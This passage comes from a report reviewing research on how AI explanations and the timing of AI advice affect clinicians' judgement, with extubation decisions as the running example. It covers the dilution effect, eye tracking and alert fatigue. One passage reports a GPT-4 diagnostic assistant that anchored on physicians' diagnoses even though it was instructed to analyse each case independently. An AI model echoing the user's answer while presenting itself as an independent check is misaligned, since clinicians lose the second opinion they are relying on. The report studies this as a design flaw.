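Röber and colleagues' interviewees also tended to prefer attribution, because they could take it in at a glance. But some distrusted it for the same reason, and one called such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable".

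Agreement is even harder to interpret than preference. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the average agreement score was 0.76 for participants who saw example cases with the system's advice, 0.63 for those who saw each input's contribution, and 0.42 for those who received advice from a traditional scoring rule. Examples were more persuasive than contributions, but the agreement score alone does not show whether the examples helped people reject wrong advice.

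An explanation's wording and layout can matter as much as the method that produces it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. When the researchers took format into account, the simpler method kept its advantage only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people mostly preferred reading sentences. If a vendor finds that clinicians prefer a new method to SHAP, the clinicians may only prefer how it is presented.

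Two studies seem to disagree about whether to show how contributions change over time. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* describes a 2026 comparison of displays for a model that predicts which patients will need a breathing tube. Clinicians rated a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells, as the most useful and easiest to use, although it was less clear at first. In the ventilator study, physicians who saw a heatmap of past contributions thought it suited research but not daily work, and the nurses were not interested either.

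The results may differ because the studies compared the heatmap with different alternatives. The intubation study used a force plot and a bar chart that also showed changes over time, whereas the ventilator study used a plain chart of the top seven inputs. A short list of groups, each with a graph of the actual measurements over 48 hours, would be simpler, and neither result rules it out for extubation. Consultants already think about how a patient has changed, but it is less clear that they need a history of the model's contributions.

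The ventilator study also found differences between professions. The physicians preferred to see the data behind a recommendation with every value and its time of measurement, while the nurses chose the version that showed only which data were available. The nurses mostly understood the chart of important inputs but doubted that it suited their work, and one physician asked what consequences to draw from it. All eight participants saw mock-ups without real patients, and the physicians had helped with earlier stages of the design, so these are early impressions.

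### Where doctors look

Even well-chosen content has no effect if clinicians don't look at it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, with 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite. Each doctor wore eye-tracking glasses while assessing six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribing fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, making four safe and two dangerously high or low.

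The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system's training

The doctors' eyes settled on the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 times) than when it was safe (704 times), a statistically significant difference. For the individual explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, and the difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself and that the explanations did not appear to protect the doctors from bad advice.

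The paper also acknowledges that the study was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. An extra 19 looks at each of four explanations would total 76, about 30% of the 258 extra looks at the screen. The explanations may therefore have attracted some extra attention, but 19 doctors were too few to confirm it.

The other main problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them closely would have found little to distinguish good advice from bad. A larger sample would not have solved this. The experiment shows that doctors notice extreme doses, but it cannot show whether a better explanation would help them reject a subtler error.

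Gaze is also an ambiguous measure. The doctors rated the past cases as much less useful than the explanations in general (1.4 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), yet they looked at the cases 6.1 times as much as expected from their share of the view, compared with 3.3 times for the list of important inputs. Text takes longer to read than a chart, so a long look may mean interest, difficulty or more words. Eye tracking is more useful for finding items that nobody looks at. A tester has to ask clinicians about the content of an item they looked at to learn whether they took it in, since ratings of usefulness are an unreliable guide.

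### Keeping the unexpected visible

The advice so far has been to show clinicians only what they need, since irrelevant details can weaken their judgement. But an explanation that contains only what experts expect will hide any unexpected input that would have revealed a mistake.

*AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework* describes a model whose most influential input was a measure of oxygenation, as any consultant would expect. The admitting department also contributed significantly, with surgical patients more likely to be extubated successfully, and gender was another important predictor. A traditional test of readiness, which compares breathing rate with the size of each breath, had much less influence. A screen restricted to the cues consultants normally use would show oxygenation and leave out the department.

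The department may be a sensible input on average, because many surgical patients need a ventilator because of an operation rather than lung disease. But if a surgical patient has since developed severe pneumonia, the department could raise the score for a reason that no longer applies. The consultant would notice this immediately if the screen showed the department.

Clinicians may not ask for such information. One of the cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because its top input "matches what I would have guessed". Röber and colleagues warn that a simple explanation can leave out information that would raise doubts, and that the danger is greatest when the information it includes agrees with what the clinician already believes.

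A common design puts a short explanation on the first screen and the details behind a button. In the ventilator interface, for example, the first level shows the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values, and the second shows the available data and the most important inputs. Both groups liked the first level, but the nurses doubted that they would use the second in practice. The researchers conclude that designers should not put necessary information only there. A warning about unusual values might catch a heart rate of 11 that someone meant to enter as 110, but it would not show that the model misuses a correct value, such as the admitting department.

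A better rule is to choose items by asking separately whether clinicians expect them to matter and whether they changed this patient's score.

| | Moved the score a lot | Moved the score little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians expect it to matter** | Show it with its value and trend | Show it if the value is worrying, and state that the score hardly reflects it |
| **Clinicians do not expect it to matter** | Show it separately, marked as unexpected | Leave it out |

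For the surgical patient with pneumonia, the first screen might show oxygenation and ventilation, followed by "Unexpected: admission under surgery raised this score more than the breathing trial did." Cough and secretions, which the York model does not use, belong in the top right cell.

The designer has to set a threshold for showing the unexpected item, for example that it must move the score more than the smallest group on the screen does. If the threshold is too low, the item will appear for nearly every patient and clinicians will stop reading it. If the same item keeps appearing above a sensible threshold, the developers should investigate the model instead of asking clinicians to correct it each time.

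They can do some of this before the system reaches the ward by going through every input with clinicians and asking what it is for. The York model's inputs include ethnicity, for instance, and someone should have to justify its use. Removing an input does not always remove its influence, because the model may recover much of the same information from other inputs, so the screen still needs room to show unexpected influences.

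## Checking whether extra information weakens expert judgement

Showing an item on the screen may do harm, even though omitting it can hide a mistake. Jia and colleagues want explanations that do not dilute the expert's decision-making, which could mean two things. They may mean the dilution effect, in which irrelevant or weak evidence makes strong evidence less persuasive. Psychologists have measured this effect since the 1970s, and it depends on what else is on the screen. Or they may have a looser worry that consultants who read the system's reasoning will do less of their own. That could happen even if every item on the screen were relevant, so it depends on how much help the system gives.

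### What irrelevant evidence should do

Suppose a consultant thinks that an extubation is as likely to fail as to succeed, then learns that the patient has a weak cough. How much this should change the estimate depends on the finding's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among patients whose extubation fails than among those whose extubation succeeds. If 45% of the first group and 5% of the second have a weak cough, the ratio is 9. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, then gives:

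odds of failure afterwards = odds of failure before × likelihood ratio

Even odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds are 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90.

Now suppose the screen also shows the patient's blood group, which is equally common in both groups of patients. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 0.90. But the blood group alone would give a probability of 0.50, so someone who averages the two findings with equal weight gets 0.70. If the blood group gets only a fifth of the weight, the average is 0.82.

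| Second finding | Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Averaged, equal weight | Averaged, one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Weakly supporting | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The last row is the most worrying. Slight drowsiness, for example, is a further reason to expect failure, but a consultant who averages the findings becomes less worried after reading about it. The error also grows with the number of items. Averaging in four irrelevant findings at equal weight would lower 0.90 to 0.58.

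Averaging in the blood group could change a decision. If only 10% of extubations on a unit fail, a weak cough with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the chance of failure to 50%. The blood group by itself leaves the chance at 10%, so averaging the two estimates gives 30%. A consultant who postpones extubation whenever the risk exceeds 40% would then remove the tube because of the blood group.

We have good reason to suspect that people do something like this. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) point to extensive evidence that people who consider cues one at a time tend to combine them by weighted addition, even where the rules of probability require multiplication. Averaging is weighted addition with weights that sum to one, so each new item reduces the weight of the others.

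### Beads and student grades

In 1975 James Shanteau, whose later review of expertise is discussed earlier in this report, tested this with coloured beads. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015) describe the experiment in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*. One box contained 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other contained the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, returning each before drawing the next, and participants estimated the chance that the beads came from the mostly white box.

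After two white beads, the average estimate was 69.3%. The next two beads, one white and one red, cancelled each other out, but the estimate fell to 64.0%. After another white and another red, it fell to 60.6%. The correct answer was about 84% throughout, so the participants were too cautious from the start, and each uninformative pair made their average estimate less accurate.

Jia and colleagues cite this experiment to support their claim that experts can struggle to ignore irrelevant information. But judging beads requires no professional knowledge, so the experiment cannot show how experts behave in their own field.

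Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley used a more natural task in 1981. People who learned that a student studied for 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about the student's grades. They made more moderate predictions, sometimes dramatically so, when they also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept.

In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) repeated the task with 160 undergraduates. They told half to expect a recorded interview about their impressions, while the others answered anonymously. The irrelevant facts included that the student was cheerful and sometimes played tennis. At least 80% of a separate group had judged each irrelevant fact worthless for predicting grades. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, the typical grade at the university.

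| Information about the student | Anonymous | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours of study and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts reduced the distance by 45% for the anonymous students and by 82% for those expecting an interview. The second group reacted to tennis and cheerfulness almost as strongly as to evidence that contradicted the hours of study. Their written thoughts suggest they did this because they read meaning into the irrelevant facts. One decided that cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and another that occasional sport showed high energy. Expecting to justify themselves made the students use more of the information but did not make them better at judging how useful it was.

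This result was found in undergraduates, and studies of professionals have not reproduced it. If it did apply to clinicians, it could be a problem for hospitals, because clinicians constantly have to justify their decisions.

### Whether experts do it too

There is more evidence on auditors than on any other profession. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews it. In a 1992 study by Karl Hackenbrack, auditors gave less extreme judgements of a company's fraud risk when they also received irrelevant evidence. Two studies from 1997 also found this dilution effect, but it was no worse when the auditors had to account for their judgements. One found that time pressure reduced the effect, perhaps because hurried auditors skipped the irrelevant material.

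Seniority seems to matter more. In *The effect of experience on the use of irrelevant evidence* (Shelton, 1999), auditors judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant evidence diluted the judgements of audit seniors, who are fairly junior despite their title, but had no detectable effect on those of managers and partners. If the same is true in medicine, a cluttered screen would harm a junior doctor's judgement more than a consultant's. However, this is a single study, and it does not prove that the managers and partners were immune.

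*Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers* (Gaeth and Shanteau, 1984) reports that irrelevant information swayed 12 students despite their experience at judging soil. A lecture on the problem barely helped. Interactive practice reduced the influence and made the judgements more accurate, and it still seemed to be working when the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later. A hospital should therefore not expect to solve the problem by telling staff in an induction talk to ignore irrelevant items.

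Eilifsen and colleagues tried changing the format of the task instead, using either probabilities or frequencies (numbers of companies instead of percentages). Their 108 participants were graduate students in auditing, 70 of whom already practised. Each estimated the likelihood of fraud from three warning signs, then received three facts with little bearing on fraud and estimated again. When these facts were good news about the company, the average estimate fell by 25 percentage points with probabilities but only 8 with frequencies. When the facts were neutral or bad news, the format made no significant difference. The advantage of frequencies was also less clear among the 63 participants who agreed with the researchers about which facts were irrelevant.

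For extubation, this modestly supports writing "15 of 100 patients like this" instead of "15%". It also suggests that an irrelevant but positive note, such as that the patient slept well and has cheerful visitors, may reduce concern about a weak cough more than a neutral fact such as the blood group.

Hotaling and colleagues studied face recognition, a skill that nearly everyone has practised for years. Nineteen students decided whether a face looked more like one man, Jones, or another, Smith. The researchers blended the two men's faces by computer so that the top and bottom halves could each give weak, medium or strong evidence. Sometimes the halves were aligned, and sometimes one was shifted sideways.

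Students were 1.4 percentage points more accurate with aligned halves than with the better half alone, but 1.9 points less accurate with shifted halves. Dilution was clear when a strong half appeared beside a shifted weak one. The researchers suggest that people sometimes see an aligned face as a single pattern, which combines the evidence correctly, but judge shifted halves separately and in effect average them. In their example, one half points to the right man with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.75. Combining them correctly gives 0.79, while switching attention between them gives 0.65.

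These effects are small, and findings about faces may not apply to bar charts. Still, the experiment gives designers another reason to arrange measurements in groups that a consultant recognises at a glance, because a list of 25 separate bars encourages readers to weigh them one by one.

### A reasonable assumption of relevance

Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to calling dilution an error. Under Grice's maxim of relation, people expect speakers to say only what is relevant. A researcher who mentions that a student plays tennis therefore implies that it matters, and a participant who gives it some weight is being cooperative. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to this assumption, based on an experiment in which people judged a product.

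This assumption is probably not the whole explanation. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that the information might be useless and that they could just predict an average grade, but the participants still diluted their predictions. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that the assumption applies to auditors, whose daily work includes separating relevant from irrelevant evidence.

The assumption is a serious problem for explanations because the screen can encourage it. If a chart headed "Reasons for this prediction" lists the patient's weight and ethnicity, a consultant will reasonably conclude that both matter. The display is then at fault, and a designer could fix it by moving such items under a heading like "Recorded, but no effect on this score". But if people average in whatever they read, relabelling won't help and the designer has to remove the items.

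Peters and Rothbart offer another explanation in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that irrelevant details change how well a person fits a category. Playing tennis may make a student seem less like a typical idler, for example, while a detail that suits the stereotype could make the prediction more extreme. A hospital should therefore check whether extra items exaggerate or weaken consultants' judgements.

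A less extreme judgement can also be a better one. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues question whether people combine evidence wrongly at all. They asked participants to judge likelihood ratios, which let them examine the size of each judgement as well as whether it rose or fell.

The researchers' benchmark for the correct probability of fraud was about 8%, but the auditors' first estimates in the probability format missed it by an average of 54 points, so most must have been far too high. Irrelevant good news moved the estimates closer to the benchmark, even though it should not have affected them. The comparison is rough because the benchmark came from an earlier version of the task without the three warning signs, but it shows that a test of dilution has to measure accuracy too.

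### Extra information in clinical work

Clinical studies have mostly measured other effects of extra information, and some of these are the opposite of dilution. In a study by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, 32 participants assessed one patient in stages, learning more about the case each time. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) reports that their confidence rose substantially while their accuracy improved only modestly. Tetlock and Boettger's students, by contrast, became less confident when they received irrelevant facts. This may be because details from a case history seem relevant to the diagnosis. Either way, a clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether the extra information helped.

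In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) tested ISABEL, software that suggests diagnoses a doctor may have missed. Paediatricians and medical students read short descriptions of sick children and recorded their decisions. They then saw ten unranked suggestions and could revise their decisions. At least one of the researchers worked for the company behind the software.

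Among the 52 participants who finished all 12 of their cases, the average number of irrelevant diagnoses per case doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. It rose from 0.4 to 0.7 for consultants and from 1.1 to 2.2 for students, which fits the finding that less experienced auditors are more susceptible. This had little effect on patient management, since participants added only 0.09 irrelevant or harmful tests per case. The number of cases in which they missed an important diagnosis fell from 5.5 to 5.0 out of 12.

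The suggestions therefore seem to have done more good than harm, but the study did not measure dilution. A doctor can add an unlikely diagnosis to a list without becoming less sure of the likely one. Participants did delete 64 important tests they had already chosen, in 44 of the 751 attempts at a case, and this is the nearest sign of weakened judgement.

Misleading information does more obvious damage. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026), some cases contained a prominent finding that suggested the wrong diagnosis. Students' accuracy was 27% without such a finding, 17% when it came at the end of the description and 11% when it came at the beginning. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which qualified doctors in specialist training also did significantly worse. This effect is distraction rather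 than dilution, because the finding draws the doctor towards a particular wrong answer. In extubation decisions, an old note of a difficult intubation at the top of the screen might have this effect.

Clinicians can also base a decision largely on a single number they did not request. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners in Cornwall about three invented patients. The doctors first planned to manage each patient without a hospital admission or urgent referral. The researchers then gave them an unrequested result that suggested a serious condition: a sepsis warning score, a blood test for clots or a cancer risk estimate.

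The new result became the focus of the consultation. The doctors felt they had to act on it or justify ignoring it, partly because it would be in the record if the patient later sued. One said it "brings me to doing Defensive Medicine, which feels awful". Some overruled the result, often after discussing it with a colleague. One overruled it after checking the individual measurements behind the sepsis score and deciding that none was far enough from normal to be alarming.

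That doctor was using the score's components as an explanation, which supports showing them. But the interviews cannot measure how often unrequested information leads to worse decisions, because the researchers designed every case so that the new result contradicted the doctor's view, and the patients had no true diagnosis against which to check the response. False alarms are also more common in general practice than in intensive care, because serious illness is rarer. Even so, a hospital should ask for a separate justification before adding another risk score to an extubation screen, because a consultant may feel unable to ignore the score even if it adds little.

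### Testing dilution with an AI explanation

None of these experiments compared clinicians' judgements when a machine-learning system's explanation did and did not include irrelevant items. Jia and colleagues report no results from the evaluation they planned, and clinicians in the ventilator study described earlier were only asked whether they preferred the shorter or the longer chart. For extubation, the argument that a shorter explanation protects judgement therefore rests on an analogy with auditors, students and soil judges.

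A hospital or vendor could test it directly by giving consultants the same advice about the same patients with three versions of the explanation.

| Version | What appears with the advice |
|---|---|
| Relevant only | Three groups of measurements that bear on the decision |
| Relevant and irrelevant | The same three groups and six accurate but irrelevant facts |
| Labelled | The same content, with the six facts under "Recorded, but no effect on this score" |

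The irrelevant facts should be chosen carefully, because experts can disagree about which facts are informative. When Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 possible signs of fraud, the managers unanimously rated only five as informative. A panel of clinicians who are not taking part should therefore rate each fact, both alone and together with the others, and at least 80% should consider it worthless for predicting the outcome. The developers should also confirm that the fact did not affect the model's score, because otherwise the label in the third version would be false.

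All three versions should keep any unexpected input that raised the score, such as the admitting department, because it helps the consultant judge whether to trust the advice.

The cases could be 18 past patients who failed extubation and 18 who did not, with each group chosen at random. The researchers would tell the consultants that half the patients failed, so that everyone starts from 50%. Each consultant would see each patient once, in one of the three versions, and the researchers would rotate the versions so that every patient appears equally often in each. The extra facts must not push the relevant ones off the screen or shrink them, because the test would then measure legibility.

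For each patient, the consultant estimates the chance that extubation will succeed and decides whether to remove the tube. If irrelevant facts dilute judgement, adding them will move average estimates towards 50%, both for patients whose relevant measurements look good and for those whose measurements look bad. For example, averages of 80% and 20% might become 70% and 30%. If both averages fell instead, the extra facts would have made the consultants more pessimistic rather than diluted their judgement.

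The researchers should then compare the estimates with what happened to the patients. One standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the extra facts make estimates less extreme without worsening the Brier score or the decisions, dilution is little reason for the hospital to object to those facts, although they may still waste time.

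The study would need about 34 consultants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of five percentage points, if the shift typically varied by ten points between consultants. Few units have that many, so several hospitals would have to take part. They should recruit a similar number of junior doctors as a separate group, because the audit results suggest that an effect could appear in juniors but not in consultants.

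The labelled version helps designers decide how to handle any dilution. If the label removes most of it, they can keep the extra facts on the screen, labelled as having had no effect. If the label makes no difference, they have to remove the facts.

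## Choosing when to show it

Even a short, relevant explanation can fail if it appears at the wrong moment. A consultant who reads "ready for extubation" before examining the patient may examine less carefully, and one who reads it after telling the team that the tube stays in may not reconsider the decision. Designers have five main options.

| When the advice appears | What speaks for it | How it fails |
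|---|---|---|
| Before the clinician has formed a view | Saves time, and can point to a patient nobody was considering | Anchoring on the advice |
| Alongside the case | Fits normal work, and the clinician can check the advice against the patient | Anchoring, though the evidence is at hand |
| After a provisional decision | The clinician has to think independently first | Dismissal of the advice, and sometimes delay |
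| On request | Interrupts nobody | Confident, busy or tired clinicians don't ask |
| As an interruption | Reaches clinicians who are not looking at the screen | Alert fatigue: after many false alarms, clinicians stop responding |

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer. That answer can be the clinician's own, which is one reason advice that arrives after a provisional decision may have little effect.

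### Who judges first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the timing of AI output with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise.

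The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, and the others agreed on 91%. Both figures are high because only 7% of the findings were present. When the AI flagged a finding, 65% of those who answered first reported it, compared with 71% of the others. The researchers looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to agree, where it is clearest who was right.

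| AI's output | Accuracy if the radiologist saw it with the X-ray | Accuracy if the radiologist answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first therefore lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If those differences are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of findings. But the groups were so small that chance could explain the differences. The calculation also weights all errors equally, although a hospital may consider a failed extubation much worse than an extra day on the ventilator.

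The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra step did not make them slower, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The order also made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, which is mildly encouraging for extubation, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the results.

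A more recent trial found less dismissal. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven of the physicians could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first recorded their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It replied with its own diagnoses and a comparison of the two sets of reasoning, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

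Physicians who used the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who used it second scored 75% before seeing its reply and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but physicians who used the AI first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who used it second were willing to revise these decisions, and their scores on them rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

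The comparison of reasoning may have helped, because it showed exactly where the physician and the AI disagreed, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw only flags and scores. But physicians who used the AI first had to ask for the comparison, so the trial's two groups differed in more than when they used the AI.

The trial also found that the AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it had not. The sample is small, and the researchers ran this analysis after noticing the problem in the transcripts, but the difference is very large. Agreement from a system that has read the clinician's answer is not an independent second opinion.

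Software can avoid this by completing and storing its analysis before it receives the clinician's view. The York extubation model does not take the consultant's opinion as an input. But a language model that reads the consultant's notes before writing the explanation could select reasons that agree with them.

The public may also care whether a doctor judges a case before seeing the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public, averaging about 25 years old, to imagine being patients in four eye consultations. In the second of two experiments, with 570 participants, the imagined doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features of an image, or one that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor either judged the image before seeing the AI's output or looked at both together.

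When the AI suggested a diagnosis, participants rated their trust in the decision at about 5.4 out of 7 if the doctor had judged the case before seeing the AI's output, and about 4.9 if not. When the AI only highlighted features, trust was about 5.5 in both cases. The order had no clear effect on whether participants would follow the doctor's advice. The participants were not real patients, and their trust does not show that judging first produces better decisions, but a consultant who has judged first still has some reason to tell the family.

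### When the decision comes before the advice

Asking for a provisional decision assumes that the clinician has time to make one and then reconsider. In an emergency, the clinician may decide before the system has enough information to advise.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the treatment of badly injured children. Thirty-five clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, listened to reports on 12 patients. Each report took about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support. In others, a screen summarised the findings as they were reported, and in half of all cases the screen also gave recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

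In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to get a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In many others, the clinician had already chosen an answer and rarely changed it. Late advice therefore did little harm, but it left most existing mistakes uncorrected. Clinicians corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers already in place when a correct recommendation appeared, and they abandoned two of the 31 right answers in place when an incorrect one appeared.

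Clinicians were nevertheless more accurate with the summary and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80), while the summary alone made no significant difference. The recommendations probably do not account for all of the improvement. The screens worked the same way until the report ended, but answers that clinicians settled on before then were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was still to come and 55% of the time when there was only the summary. Part of this gap arises because the 64% excludes clinicians who later corrected a mistake, but chance may also have contributed.

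An earlier recommendation would reach more clinicians before they decide, but the system would have less information and make more mistakes. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a system could instead show how likely a missing result is to change its recommendation and how long that result will take. For extubation, the screen might show that the breathing trial is likely to change the score and takes at least 30 minutes.

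Software can also update its advice continuously. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested software that listens to a consultation and keeps a list of possible diagnoses on the screen, with brief reasons. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the software and some without any diagnostic aid. The researchers list the company that makes the software among their affiliations.

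The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with it. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion, and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The second figure is how often doctors made the same mistake independently, so only the extra 17 points could be over-reliance. That difference was not statistically significant. The study did not test showing the suggestion later, so it cannot show whether waiting would have reduced any over-reliance or the benefit.

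### Waiting to be asked

Help on request works if clinicians know when they need it. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* cites evidence that they are generally accurate at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. Some already use general-purpose language models this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described forming their own ideas first, then using a language model to check them. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which measures such as hiding the advice until people asked for it reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but took more time.

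Overcautious clinicians rarely feel uncertain, so help on request is poorly suited to correcting them. A consultant who is wrongly confident that a patient should stay on the ventilator, for example, has no reason to ask.

Clinicians may also stop asking as a shift goes on. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of the decision support system SHAKED in a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift.

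A 28% hourly reduction in the odds compounds quickly. Suppose a doctor opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, or odds of 1.5 to 1. After four hours, the odds are 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.40, which is a probability of 29%. After eight hours, the probability is about 10%. This assumes that the odds fall at the same rate throughout the shift.

Yesil blames fatigue, but time on shift does not measure tiredness. The department may also have been busier later in shifts, or doctors may have had more patients to finish before going home. Whatever the cause, a hospital should not expect a consultant to open a separate program as readily on the evening round as on the morning round. It should also measure use by hour, because a good average could hide that nobody opens the tool in the evening.

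### The arithmetic of interruption

Interruptions reach clinicians who would never have asked for the model's output. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, includes a large American study in which a model prompted clinicians to talk to patients about serious illness, and documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. But such a prompt is useful even if the model has slightly misjudged the patient's risk. False alerts are a more serious problem for alarms, and they can greatly outnumber true ones even if the system seems accurate.

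Suppose a system checks 100 patients, five of whom are deteriorating. It detects 80% of the deteriorating patients (its sensitivity) and correctly raises no alert for 90% of the others (its specificity).

- True alerts: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Missed patients: 5 − 4 = 1
- False alerts: 95 × (1 − 0.90) = 9.5

Staff therefore get 13.5 alerts on average, of which only 30% are true. If each false alert takes two minutes to clear, staff spend 19 minutes on them in total. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but usually miss more patients.

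The proportion of true alerts also depends on how common the condition is. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to extubation, with invented figures for how many patients are ready.

| What the alert looks for | Patients it should find, per 100 checked | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Readiness for extubation, checked before the morning round | 25 | 20 | 7.5 | 73% |
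| Readiness that began in the past hour | 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |

The last two rows could describe the same model on the same ward. A check before the morning round finds everyone who became ready overnight, but an hourly check repeatedly looks for a rare event. The same few patients might cause many of the false alerts, which would be easier to fix than false alerts spread across the ward. To predict how annoying the alerts will be, the hospital therefore needs to know how often the system will check and how many patients will be in the relevant state each time, as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

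An explanation can help a nurse dismiss a false alert faster. If the message shows that the score changed because of one low oxygen reading, the nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. Without a reason, the nurse has to search for the problem. One of Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists complained of spending time searching for something that "ultimately" was not there. But an explanation only speeds up dismissal this way if nurses keep reading the reasons, and after enough false alerts they may dismiss the message unread.

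### Advice and explanation at different moments

So far, this section has treated the advice and its explanation as one thing, but a designer can show them at different times. A consultant could see the evidence before the recommendation, see both at once, or see the reasons only after disagreeing with the recommendation. The studies above offer little guidance on which timing is best.

| Study | When the advice appeared | When the explanation appeared | What the researchers varied |
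|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | With the X-ray or after a first answer | No explanation beyond a confidence score | Timing of the advice |
| Everett and colleagues | Before or after the physician's own answer | With the advice | Timing of both together, and access to the comparison |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | At the end of the report | A summary of findings built up throughout | Whether each appeared, but not when |
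| Cusacovich and colleagues | Throughout the consultation | With the advice | Whether the software was available |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Before or after the imagined doctor's judgement | Not studied | Type and timing of the AI support |

None of these studies changed when the explanation appeared while keeping the timing of the advice the same, so their results are evidence about when to give advice. Any rule about when to explain that advice is still a guess.

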